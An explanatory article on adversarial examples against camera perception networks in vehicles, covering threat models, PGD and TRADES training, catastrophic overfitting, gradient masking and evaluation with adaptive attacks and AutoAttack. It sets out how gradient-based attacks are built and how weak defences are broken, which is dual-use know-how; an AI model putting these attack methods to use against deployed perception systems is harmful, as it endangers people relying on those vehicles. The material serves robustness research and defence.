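# Adversarial training and certified robustness for perception networks in safety-critical systems

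## Small perturbations and what robustness means for a perception network

A perception network is a neural network that turns sensor data, most often camera images, into a description of the surroundings, including which objects are present, where they are, and which part of the image is road. Cars, drones, aircraft and mobile robots use these descriptions to steer. Since 2013 researchers have known that a change to an image too small for a person to notice can make such a network give a wrong answer, often with high confidence. Two families of methods address this. Adversarial training lowers the error rate under such changes by training the network on images that an algorithm has altered to cause errors. Robustness certificates are mathematical proofs that no alteration below a stated size changes the output on a given image. Both concern small changes to the network's numerical input.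 A vehicle also meets sensor noise, blur, rain and places unlike any in the training data, and the definitions alone don't establish whether the methods help in those conditions.

### From the camera to the controls

A camera sensor's raw reading is an ideal signal plus noise, which *A Reference-Free Framework for Evaluating Single-Frame ISP Pipelines* (2026) models as the sum of a part that depends on the signal and a part that doesn't. Photons arrive at random and the readout electronics add a noise floor, so a camera that brightens a dark frame also brightens its noise. According to *RawVLA* (2026), a paper on robotic manipulation, exposure time and analogue gain set the scale of the signal before a converter rounds it to discrete steps. An image signal processor then turns the raw data into an ordinary colour picture. According to *FreqAdapt* (2026), the usual steps are demosaicing (filling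 in the colours that each sensor cell did not measure), white balance, colour correction, tone mapping, denoising, sharpening and gamma correction, and errors can accumulate from one step to the next.

The network receives this picture as a list of numbers, x. If the network is a detector, it outputs a box, a class such as car or pedestrian, and a confidence score for each object it finds. According to *Perception component design*, part of the documentation for the open-source driving system Autoware, a tracker then gives each detected object an identity and estimates its velocity, a prediction module extrapolates its path, and the result goes to the planner, which chooses the vehicle's own path. A controller turns that path into steering and braking. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of sensor attacks, describes much the same layout in cars, ground robots and drones. Some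 newer driving systems combine perception and planning in a single trained model, whose parts exchange internal features instead of boxes. A perturbation can pass through those features towards the controls, a risk that *AD²* (2026) examines.

A perturbation can enter at any point before the network. It can be part of the scene (a sticker on a sign, fog), arise in the sensor or the image processor (noise, a wrong exposure), or come from software that alters the finished picture. Most work on adversarial training and certificates adds the perturbation δ directly to the finished picture x, so the network receives x + δ. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) calls direct access to the model's input a common and often implicit assumption. The image processor's tone mapping and denoising do more than add numbers to pixels, so a limit on δ in pixel values does not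 convert simply into a limit on noise at the sensor.

Processing after the network can reduce the effect of an error or make it worse. Autoware includes an interpolator that retains an object for a short time when the detector misses it. Many trackers use a Kalman filter, which predicts each object's position in the next frame from its estimated position and velocity. The step that matches new detections to these predictions may reject detections that don't fit. Wu, Chan and colleagues (2026) tested how much protection this gives in *Adversarial Tracking*. In a driving simulator, they perturbed camera frames with a strength of 8, aiming to fill the picture with false boxes, and ran four trackers on the detector's output. With the detector YOLOv3, HOTA, a tracking score that combines detection quality with consistency of identities, fell from 53–56% to 15–17%. With YOLOv4 it fell to 25–27%.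 The filter did not prevent these drops. Tracking was largely unaffected only in the first few frames, when the attack produced few false boxes because it improved its perturbation by a single step per frame. A single fixed perturbation for all frames did less damage, partly because its false objects were mostly birds or chairs, which vehicle-tracking systems often filter out.

Prediction can make a perception error worse. Zhang and colleagues describe a case in which the perception network detects a phantom car at medium distance, the prediction module extrapolates an imminent collision, and the planner brakes hard. They also stress that an error in one component does not guarantee harm at the level of the vehicle.

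### Adversarial examples, threat models and norms

An adversarial example is an input that someone has modified so that a trained model gets it wrong. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, a public ranking of robust image classifiers, write the condition as follows. The network f gives a score to each class c, the correct class is y, and Δ is the set of perturbations under consideration. A perturbation δ succeeds if

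$$\arg\max_c f(x+\delta)_c \neq y \quad\text{and}\quad \delta \in \Delta .$$

Without the restriction to Δ, an attacker could replace a stop sign with a picture of a tree, and the correct answer would then be "tree". Δ is the core of the threat model, the exact statement of what a claim of robustness covers. Carlini and colleagues argue that a threat model should also specify the attacker's goal (any error, or one particular error), knowledge and capabilities, and that a claim of robustness without a threat model is either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute. The usual assumption about knowledge is the most pessimistic one, a white-box attacker who knows the network and all its parameters.

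Δ is nearly always a ball, meaning all perturbations whose size is at most a budget ε. Two measures of size dominate:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| , \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}.$$

The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any pixel value, and the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. An ordinary digital image stores each colour value of each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide by 255 so that values run from 0 to 1. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 therefore allows all the values to change at once, each independently by up to 8 levels, or about 3% of the full range. A red value of 120, for example, can end anywhere from 112 to 128. Croce and colleagues use 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32 × 32 pixel colour images in ten classes, and 4/255 for ImageNet, a much larger set of higher-resolution photographs. Their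 ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5.

The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms allow quite different perturbations. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 allows one value to change by half its full range, which an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 forbids. If the perturbation is spread evenly over the picture, the same ℓ2 budget allows each value to change by only about 2.3 levels on the 0–255 scale. The ℓ∞ budget allows every value to change by 8 levels, which gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 1.74. A claim such as "robust at ε = 0.5" is therefore meaningful only if the norm is stated.

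These budgets are conventions, chosen to be small enough that the true label should stay the same. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that 8/255 is unrealistically strong, since even simple detectors pick out the perturbed images almost perfectly, and that results on CIFAR-10 generalise poorly to larger images. Detectability matters if an attacker needs to stay hidden, but it matters less if the budget serves as a safety margin. The objection about resolution applies in both cases, since vehicle cameras produce images far larger than CIFAR-10's 32 × 32 pixels.

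### Clean, robust and certified accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the network gets right. The ideal measure of robustness is the share it gets right under every perturbation in Δ. Computing that share exactly is generally infeasible (for ℓp balls it is NP-hard even with a single-layer network, as Croce and colleagues note), so researchers estimate it from above and below. Robust accuracy is the share the network still gets right under the strongest attack tried. It is an upper estimate, because a better attack might cause more errors. Certified accuracy is the share for which a method proves that the network is right under every perturbation in Δ. It is a lower bound, because the method can fail to find a proof for an image that is safe.

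Suppose a network gets 900 of 1,000 test images right, an attack breaks 300 of those, and a proof method certifies 450 of the 900. Clean accuracy is 90%, robust accuracy 60% and certified accuracy 45%. The true robust accuracy is between 45% and 60%, because 150 images survived the attack but aren't certified. For comparison, the most robust CIFAR-10 model listed in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy at 8/255.

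A small test in *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2025) shows how loose the upper estimate can be. A large image classifier correctly labelled every image in a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, a one-step attack reduced its accuracy to 89.4%. An attack that repeated the step many times with the same budget reduced it to 8.4%, so someone who ran only the one-step attack would have wrongly concluded that the network was fairly robust.

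### Why tiny changes add up

The phenomenon is older than deep learning. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces it to work on linear spam filters in 2004, with a precursor in 1988. In 2013 two groups independently found that they could efficiently generate inputs that fool a model by following its gradient. One of the groups, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They altered unrelated photographs so that AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, classified them as ostriches. The average change was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two levels out of 255. Many of the altered images also fooled networks with a different design or different training data, so the effect was not a quirk of one training run.

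Early explanations blamed the extreme non-linearity of deep networks. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued the reverse. Take the simplest possible classifier, a linear score w·x, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. After a perturbation the score is

$$w\cdot(x+\delta) = w\cdot x + w\cdot\delta .$$

If no input value may change by more than ε, a linear score increases most when every value with a positive weight rises by ε and every value with a negative weight falls by ε. The increase is ε Σ|wᵢ|, or εmn for n values with an average absolute weight of m. If m stays the same, the increase grows in proportion to n, even though the ℓ∞ size of the perturbation remains ε.

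Here is a small case. A linear detector looks at a 32 × 32 colour picture and reports a pedestrian when the score is above zero. Each of its 3,072 weights is either +0.01 or −0.01, and a certain picture scores +0.5. At ε = 8/255 ≈ 0.0314, the worst perturbation moves each value in the harmful direction and takes 0.000314 off the score each time. That is nothing much on its own, but 3,072 such changes take off 0.96. The score drops to −0.46 and the pedestrian is gone. (This assumes that no value sits so close to 0 or 1 that it can't move the full distance.)

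If each change keeps its size but its direction is chosen at random, most of the effects cancel. The total shift then has a standard deviation of 0.0314 × 0.01 × √3072 ≈ 0.017, and flipping the decision would take a shift almost 29 times as large. When all n weights are equal in size, the worst-case shift is √n times the typical random shift, which is about 55 times here and about 388 times for a 224 × 224 colour picture. Larger inputs tend to come with smaller weights, so the worst-case shift need not grow in proportion to n, but this ratio does not depend on the size of the weights.

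Goodfellow and colleagues confirmed the linear case on handwritten digits. A linear classifier that told 3s from 7s with 1.6% error had 99% error after the worst perturbation at ε = 0.25. They defended this large budget by arguing that the digits are essentially black and white. For deep networks the argument is only an approximation. It assumes that the network behaves linearly all the way from the original image to the perturbed one, but *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the two images lie in different linear regions, with more non-linearity along the adversarial direction than along a random one. The weaker claim that many small changes pointing the same way accumulate probably still holds. The linear approximation also has some use, since perturbations built on it do fool deep networks.

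### Three questions under one word

"Robust" can mean that a network's output survives the worst perturbation in a small set, that it survives random sensor noise, or that the network is correct on scenes unlike its training data. Gupta and Passerone treat adversarial inputs, noisy or distorted inputs, and distribution shift as separate requirements.

A network that withstands random noise can still fail under the worst-case perturbation. Szegedy and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to images of digits, and two of their small networks made no errors. Smaller crafted perturbations, of about 0.06, made the same networks misclassify every image. Training on noise barely helps. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on images with a random +ε or −ε added to each pixel, and it still misclassified 86.2% of crafted inputs, compared with 89.4% without the noise.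 Random tests are also weak at finding rare failures. Carlini and colleagues point out that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails once in a billion. A camera running at 30 frames a second reaches a billion frames in about 386 days, so a fleet would encounter such failures routinely. That is a reason to care about the worst case even if nobody attacks the vehicles.

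A proof of robustness to every perturbation in a small set covers noise only when the noise stays inside that set. For example, a detector might report a lit signal lamp when one particular pixel reads above 100. If that pixel reads 110 in a given frame, no change of up to 8 levels can alter the output, so the detector is provably robust at 8/255 on that frame. Sensor noise with a standard deviation of 10 levels would still alter the output about one time in six. Weaker noise can also leave the set. At a standard deviation of 4 levels, roughly 140 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image change by more than 8, so the proof no longer applies.

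A detector that withstands both worst-case changes and random noise can still be wrong in new conditions. On a wet road with a low sun, for example, a reflection could raise the lamp detector's pixel to 200 while the lamp is off. The detector would then wrongly report that the lamp is on, and no 8-level change, and practically no noise of that strength, would alter its output. A certificate covers only images close to the one it was computed for, so a certificate for an image of a sunny afternoon does not cover an image of a rainy night.

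Finally, accuracy on new scenes does not imply either kind of stability. The linear pedestrian detector might score +0.5 on every pedestrian in unfamiliar cities and still miss all of them under the worst perturbation at 8/255. A lamp detector that reads 110 at every new junction would fail one time in six under the noise.

The standard scores differ in the same way. Croce and colleagues rank networks by the worst case under ℓ∞ and ℓ2 perturbations. For common corruptions such as noise, blur and fog, where no adversary chooses the image, they use average accuracy over types and severities. The properties are logically independent but can still occur together in practice. Carlini and colleagues think that a network which fails under small ℓp perturbations will almost certainly fail under more realistic threat models too, but they warn that a network which withstands small perturbations may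 still fail under those models.

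## How adversarial training works

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights, θ, to lower a loss L(θ, x, y), which measures how wrong the network is about an image x whose correct label is y. For a classifier, the loss is usually the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class. The training program runs a small batch of images forwards through the network to compute the loss, then works backwards through the layers to compute the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. It then changes the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The backward pass can also compute the gradient with respect to the pixels. Adversarial training uses this pixel gradient to change each image so that the loss rises, before updating the weights.

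### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal as

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner problem is to find the perturbation of a single image, within the budget, that raises the loss most, which amounts to attacking the current network. The outer problem is to find the weights that minimize the average of this worst-case loss over the data distribution D. If the average were close to zero, hardly any image would have a perturbation in Δ that fools the network.

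That conclusion depends on finding the true maximum for every image, which is generally infeasible, so every practical method approximates it.

### Projected gradient descent

The standard approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD). The name comes from descending on the negative of the loss, so in effect it climbs. For an ℓ∞ budget ε and a step size α it works like this:

1. Random start: draw a random change between −ε and +ε for each pixel value.
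2. Signed gradient step: compute the pixel gradient at the current picture, then add α to every value whose gradient is positive and subtract α where it is negative.
3. Projection: if a value's total change now exceeds ε in either direction, set it back to ε or −ε.
4. Clipping: if a value has left the valid range of 0 to 255, set it back to the nearest end.

Steps 2 to 4 repeat a fixed number of times. In symbols, with Π standing for projection and clipping,

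$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big).$$

In this example, a picture has two pixels with values 120 and 250, the budget is 8 levels and the step size is 4. The loss near this picture is 2 + 0.02a + 0.05b − 0.02ab, where a and b are the changes to the two pixels. Its gradient is (0.02 − 0.02b, 0.05 − 0.02a), and the loss of the unperturbed picture is 2.00.

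Suppose the random start is (−3, +2), where the loss is 2.16. The gradient there is (−0.02, +0.11), so the step subtracts 4 from the first change and adds 4 to the second, giving (−7, +6). Both changes are within the budget, but the second pixel would be 256, so clipping reduces its change to +5. The loss is now 2.81 and the gradient is (−0.08, +0.19), so the next step gives (−11, +9). Projection reduces this to (−8, +8), and clipping then reduces it to (−8, +5), where the loss is 2.89.

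The true maximum is 3.04, at (+8, −8). The same two steps would have reached it from a random start of (+4, −2). So PGD can stop at a local maximum, and the starting point determines which one it reaches.

Mądry and colleagues investigated how much this matters in real networks by running PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of several test images. The runs ended at many different points, typically about as far apart as random points in the ball, but the final losses were tightly clustered with no outliers. They conjectured that a network trained to withstand PGD would withstand any attack that relies on gradients alone, but conceded that isolated, much higher maxima could exist where gradient methods don't find them.

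For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used 7 steps of 2 pixel levels each, within a budget of 8 levels. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe a more recent recipe as consistent with earlier work. It uses 10 steps, each a quarter of the budget, and trains for 100 epochs (passes through the training set). The network also has to be large enough. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, the networks assigned every image to the same class, although the same designs learned the task from unperturbed images.

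### Why the approximate maximum is good enough, and when it isn't

The weight update treats the perturbed picture as fixed. But the worst perturbation depends on the weights, so it isn't obvious that the gradient at today's worst perturbation is the right one to follow. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, covers this. If the loss is smooth in the weights and exactly one perturbation δ* attains the maximum, then

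$$\nabla_\theta \max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) = \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta^*, y).$$

For a very small change in the weights, the program can therefore ignore the movement of δ*.

Neither condition quite holds. Common network layers have kinks where the gradient is undefined, but Mądry and colleagues consider these harmless because training practically never lands on one. More seriously, PGD returns a local maximum. They argue that the theorem still applies to a smaller set of perturbations around that maximum, so the update makes progress against those. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that the theorem "does not strictly apply" and relies on good results in practice. According to *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023), the version of the theorem for non-smooth networks requires an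 optimal perturbation, and a suboptimal one can give a zero gradient that stalls training.

Training on an exact worst-case perturbation can still raise the worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues had inferred from Danskin's theorem that stepping against the gradient at any maximiser lowers this loss, but *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gave a counterexample. The inference can fail when perturbations tie for the highest loss. Suppose a network has two weights, u and v, both zero, and two equally bad perturbations. Perturbation A gives a loss of 1 + 2u + v, and perturbation B gives 1 − u + v. Training on A alone with a learning rate of 0.1 moves the weights to u = −0.2 and v = −0.1. The loss under A falls to 0.5, but the loss under B rises to 1.1, which raises the worst-case loss. A smaller learning rate would shrink the rise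 but not remove it. Lowering v alone by 0.1 would have reduced both losses to 0.9.

Latorre and colleagues propose an update based on a correct reading of the theorem. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes it as finding the best weighted combination of the gradients from several perturbations. On CIFAR-10, the update raised robustness faster than PGD early in training. But PGD training still does better on networks with ReLU activations and batch normalisation, both very common, and Latorre and colleagues say that current theory can't explain why. The case for the standard procedure is therefore mostly empirical, based on the steady fall in loss on perturbed training images.

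### TRADES: separate terms for accuracy and stability

The min-max objective compares the output on the perturbed image with the correct label, so it does not distinguish images the network already gets wrong from those it gets wrong only when they are perturbed. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2019) separates the two by splitting the robust error into the error on unmodified images and a "boundary error", the share of images that the network classifies correctly but that lie within ε of the decision boundary.

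A toy example shows why accuracy and robustness can conflict. The inputs are points on a line, and the correct label alternates between intervals of width ε, the farthest an attacker can move an input. A classifier that follows this pattern is right on every unperturbed input, but an attacker can flip any of its answers by moving the input into a neighboring interval. Always predicting the same label prevents such flips but gives the wrong answer half the time.

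Their method, TRADES, gives each kind of failure its own term. In the usual implementation, where f(x) is the network's list of class probabilities, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x), y\big) + \beta \max_{\delta\in\Delta}\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+\delta)\big)\Big].$$

CE is the cross-entropy on the unmodified image. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the probabilities on the perturbed image have moved from the original ones. The weight β (1/λ in the original paper) sets how much the divergence counts relative to the cross-entropy. If a network gives "car" a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.6 on the perturbed one, and there is only one other class, the cross-entropy is 0.105 and the divergence is 0.226. At β = 6 the total loss is 1.46, of which the divergence contributes 1.36. A larger β increases robustness but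 lowers clean accuracy.

PGD cannot start from the unmodified image when it maximizes this divergence. The divergence is at its minimum there, so its gradient is zero and the search would never move. Zhang and colleagues therefore first add a tiny amount of random noise to the image.

### Single-step training and its collapse

Each attack step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, and so does the weight update. Seven-step PGD training therefore needs eight passes in each direction per batch, compared with one for ordinary training, and ten-step training needs eleven. Attempts to reduce this computation have mostly focused on using fewer attack steps.

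The attack that needs the least computation is the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, which takes one step of the full budget, δ = ε sign(∇ₓL). "Free" adversarial training needs even less each time it processes a batch, because it uses a single backward pass to update both the perturbation and the weights. It repeats each batch several times so that the perturbation can build up. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, timed the methods on one graphics card, training each until it reached 45% accuracy under a strong PGD attack on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255.

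| Training method | Forward-backward passes per batch | Seconds per epoch | Epochs needed | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Free", each batch repeated 8 times | 1 | 13.1 | 80 | 17.4 |
| Single step, random start | 2 | 25.4 | 15 | 6.3 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 8 | 104.9 | 10 | 17.5 |

The measured times per epoch are in a ratio of about 1 to 1.9 to 8, almost exactly the ratio of the pass counts. "Free" training loses its advantage because it needs many more epochs.

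Without the random start listed in the single-step row, Wong and colleagues' network had 85% clean accuracy but 0% accuracy under PGD, a failure they called catastrophic overfitting. It happens suddenly. In one run in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0% around epoch 23, while accuracy under the single-step attack used in training jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%.

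The two-pixel picture shows how this can happen. Both gradients are positive at the unperturbed picture, so the single-step attack raises both pixels and, after clipping, ends at (+8, +5). The loss there is 1.61, down from 2.00 at the start, although another perturbation has a loss of 3.04. The full-length step overshoots because the gradient changes direction within the budget. Training on such a picture does not address the network's real weakness. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) found that a few "adversarial" examples with a lower loss than the original image appear before the collapse.

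Wong and colleagues thought that the random start helped by giving the network more varied perturbations. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by forcing every perturbation in PGD training to the corners of the ball, where each pixel value changes by exactly ε. That removed the variety, but accuracy under attack barely changed (50.6% against 50.5%). I find this fairly convincing evidence against the variety explanation. They think the random start helps because it makes the final perturbation shorter on average, so the linear approximation behind the single step is more accurate. A single step of 7 levels instead of 8, with no randomness, did about as well as the random start (45.4% against 45.6%, with both runs stopped before any collapse). The random start stopped working at a budget of 10 levels, where accuracy under PGD was again 0%.

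GradAlign, one remedy for catastrophic overfitting, adds a penalty when the loss gradient with respect to the pixels has different directions at the image and at a random nearby point. *SORA* (2026) lists several other types of remedy, including adaptive step sizes and better starting perturbations. Researchers are still debating the cause. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) likens the collapse to a backdoor, in which the network learns to recognise the attack's pattern as a trigger, while *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) attributes it to a drift in the weights. Wong and colleagues used a precaution that takes little compute: they periodically ran PGD on a few training images and stopped training when accuracy on them dropped.

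### Robust overfitting and the need for data

Multi-step training gradually overfits. After a certain point, further training continues to lower the loss on perturbed training images but raises it on perturbed test images. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) found this robust overfitting to be a dominant effect, whereas long training does little harm in ordinary deep learning. Early stopping, which keeps an earlier version of the network, reduced the robust test error from 31.1% to 28.4% in one CIFAR-10 experiment with an ℓ2 budget of 128/255. With early stopping alone, plain PGD training matched the best methods of the time, which suggests that some of the gains reported for more sophisticated methods came from stopping at a better moment.

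Adversarial weight perturbation, another countermeasure, perturbs the network's weights as well as the input images. Before each update, the program shifts the weights a small distance in the direction that raises the loss on the perturbed images, computes the gradient at the shifted weights, and applies it to the original weights. This favours weights that still perform well when changed slightly, and such weights tend to work better on new images.

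Training on more images addresses the problem directly. The stability term in TRADES doesn't use labels, so it can be computed on unlabelled images. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes a version in which an ordinarily trained network labels the extra images, which are then used in both terms. Where suitable photographs are scarce, an image generator trained on the original training set can produce new images, which a classifier labels in the same way. The labels may be wrong and the generated images may be unrealistic, and neither source adds kinds of scenes missing from the collected images.

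### Starting from a pre-trained network

Developers with a few thousand images for a specialized task rarely train a network from scratch. They usually take one already trained on a large general collection and fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on the new task. Ordinary pre-training does not by itself protect a network against adversarial attacks. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ding and Wang, 2026) reports that an image transformer with 96% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 scored 0% under every attack tested.

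*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compared 40 pre-trained networks on six small datasets, using both plain adversarial training and TRADES and three amounts of fine-tuning. It tested each resulting network on clean images, perturbations in three norms and common corruptions. TRADES did better overall, especially with larger networks. The best starting point depended on the amount of fine-tuning. With 50 epochs of fine-tuning on all weights, convolutional networks with ordinary supervised pre-training did best, and the best adversarially pre-trained network ranked ninth. With 5 epochs, or when only the last layer was trained, adversarially pre-trained networks took the top three places. Ordinary pre-training can therefore be the better start if the developer follows it with long adversarial fine-tuning, which the guide estimates takes about ten times as much computation as ordinary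 fine-tuning.

The guide also recommends fine-tuning adversarially pre-trained networks with a different loss from the one used in pre-training. This advice has weaker support because all the adversarially pre-trained networks in the guide had used plain adversarial training. The different loss was therefore always TRADES, which performed better anyway. The tests covered only classification tasks and networks with at most 90 million weights, so the rankings may not hold for a vehicle's object detector.

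Wang and colleagues tried to reduce the memory that adversarial training uses. They ran one epoch of adversarial training, added up the size of each weight's gradient, and found that the top 5% of weights accounted for 68% of the total. They then fine-tuned only those weights. On the 85-million-weight transformer ViT-B, accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack was 44.4%, compared with 43.6% when all weights could change and 41.6% for LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. On two other transformers, training only the top 5% gave accuracy under attack 1 to 3 points lower than full fine-tuning did. Clean accuracy was lower on all three.

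Peak memory fell by about 15%, but the time per step stayed about the same (1.11 against 1.12 seconds) because the program still runs every attack step and computes the full gradient. Fine-tuning therefore shortens adversarial training mainly by needing fewer epochs, and each batch still takes several times as long as in standard training.

### What a low training loss leaves open

Adversarial training computes its loss at the perturbations its own attack finds, so this loss, like robust accuracy, can make a network look more robust than it is. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had 50.0% accuracy against the 7-step attack used in training and 45.8% when the same attack ran for 20 steps.

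A network's measured robustness depends on the attacks used to test it. Gonçalves and colleagues trained a network that scored 49.1% under 20-step PGD and 44.3% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Adding their module raised the PGD score by 9.5 points but the AutoAttack score by only 3.0, so about two-thirds of the apparent improvement disappeared under the stronger test.

The training objective doesn't include perturbations outside the set Δ, so robustness within Δ may not extend to them. The digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues trained with a perturbation budget of 0.3 lost accuracy sharply just beyond that budget.

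Exact verification is feasible only for very small networks. Wong and colleagues used an exact solver on a small digit classifier trained with PGD and proved 96.7% of test images safe at a perturbation budget of 0.1, while 97.7% were still classified correctly under attack at that budget. At 0.3, the budget used in training, the problem was too large to solve in reasonable time.

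## What adversarial training achieves and what it costs

Researchers mostly measure robustness by attacking the network, and for several years many published defences scored well only because the attacks were weak. Adversarially trained networks kept most of their measured robustness when the attacks improved. The best network on the main public ranking withstands the standard attacks on about three-quarters of CIFAR-10 test images when each pixel value can change by up to 8/255 of its range, but it misclassifies noticeably more unmodified images than the best ordinary networks do.

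### Gradient masking

PGD works only if the gradient points towards a higher loss. A defence can remove that information without removing the harmful perturbations, which is called gradient masking. Suppose a defence rounds each pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16. Values of 124, 125 and 126 all become 128, so the gradient is zero and gives PGD no direction. But lowering 125 by the full budget of 8 levels gives 117, which rounds to 112. The network then receives a change of 16 levels, twice the budget. The defence could therefore do well in a naive PGD test even though it increases the worst-case change to the network's input.

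Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed how to attack such defences. For a step like the rounding, they run the forward pass unchanged but compute the backward pass as if the step did nothing. If a defence adds randomness, they average the gradient over many draws. If it runs a long inner loop that makes gradients vanish or explode, they rewrite the search in variables that avoid the loop. They examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the new attacks broke six of them completely and one partially. The other two used forms of adversarial training. One of these, the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, still had 47% accuracy under attack at a budget of 0.031, about 8 levels.

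Athalye and colleagues also listed warning signs of masking, such as a one-step attack outperforming an iterative one, or an attack that ignores gradients outperforming one that uses them. Accuracy should also fall to zero when the attacker can change the image without limit, so a defence that stays above zero is probably masking its gradients. Researchers began to treat the list as a test that a defence could pass. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warned against this in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, because some defences that inject random noise mask their gradients without showing the listed signs.

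The usual remedy is an adaptive attack, one designed for the particular defence. By 2020 nearly all new defences came with such a test, but Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, circumvented all thirteen that they examined. Their attacks used existing tools and were simpler than those in the original tests. Many of the original tests had reused an attack built for another defence, or had maximised a loss that could rise without the network making an error. Several defences combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone, probably because the attack used in training was too weak. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

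### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, automated a minimum test instead. They blamed PGD's failures partly on its fixed step size and partly on the cross-entropy loss. With two classes, the gradient of that loss is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct class. If the correct class leads by 5 in the network's raw scores, 1 − p is 0.0067. Multiplying all the scores by 100 changes none of the network's decisions, but the lead becomes 500 and 1 − p falls to about 10⁻²¹⁷, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. Their replacement, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), cancels the scale:

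$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}.$$

Here z_y is the score of the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. Scores of 5, 3 and 1 give −0.5 if the first class is correct, and so do scores of 500, 300 and 100. The value is positive only when the network is wrong. On one CIFAR-10 defence with 81.3% clean accuracy, an attack using cross-entropy reduced accuracy to 79.7%, and an attack using a version of DLR reduced it to 41.2%.

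AutoAttack, their test, runs four attacks and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds:

1. APGD-CE is PGD on the cross-entropy loss with an automatic step size. The step starts at twice the budget and halves when progress stalls, and the search then resumes from the best point found.
2. Targeted APGD-DLR runs the same search on the DLR loss, aiming in turn at nine wrong classes with high scores.
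3. Targeted FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer.
4. Square Attack is a random search that sees only the output scores. It uses no gradients, so masking them doesn't stop it.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published deterministic models. Robust accuracy was lower than the original paper reported for all but one model, and by more than 10 percentage points for 13. One CIFAR-10 model fell from a reported 66.9% to 26.9%. The network of Mądry and colleagues lost only 3 points, from 47.0% to 44.0%, and ended up ahead of several defences that had been reported as more robust.

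AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness. A defence called k-winners-take-all keeps only the largest values in each layer, so tiny input changes make the output jump and the gradients become useless. It had a reported accuracy of 52.4%, which AutoAttack reduced to 18.5%. Croce and colleagues then ran Square Attack from 30 starting points instead of one, which reduced it further to 7.4%. They added a warning to AutoAttack that appears whenever Square Attack finds noticeably more errors than the gradient-based attacks.

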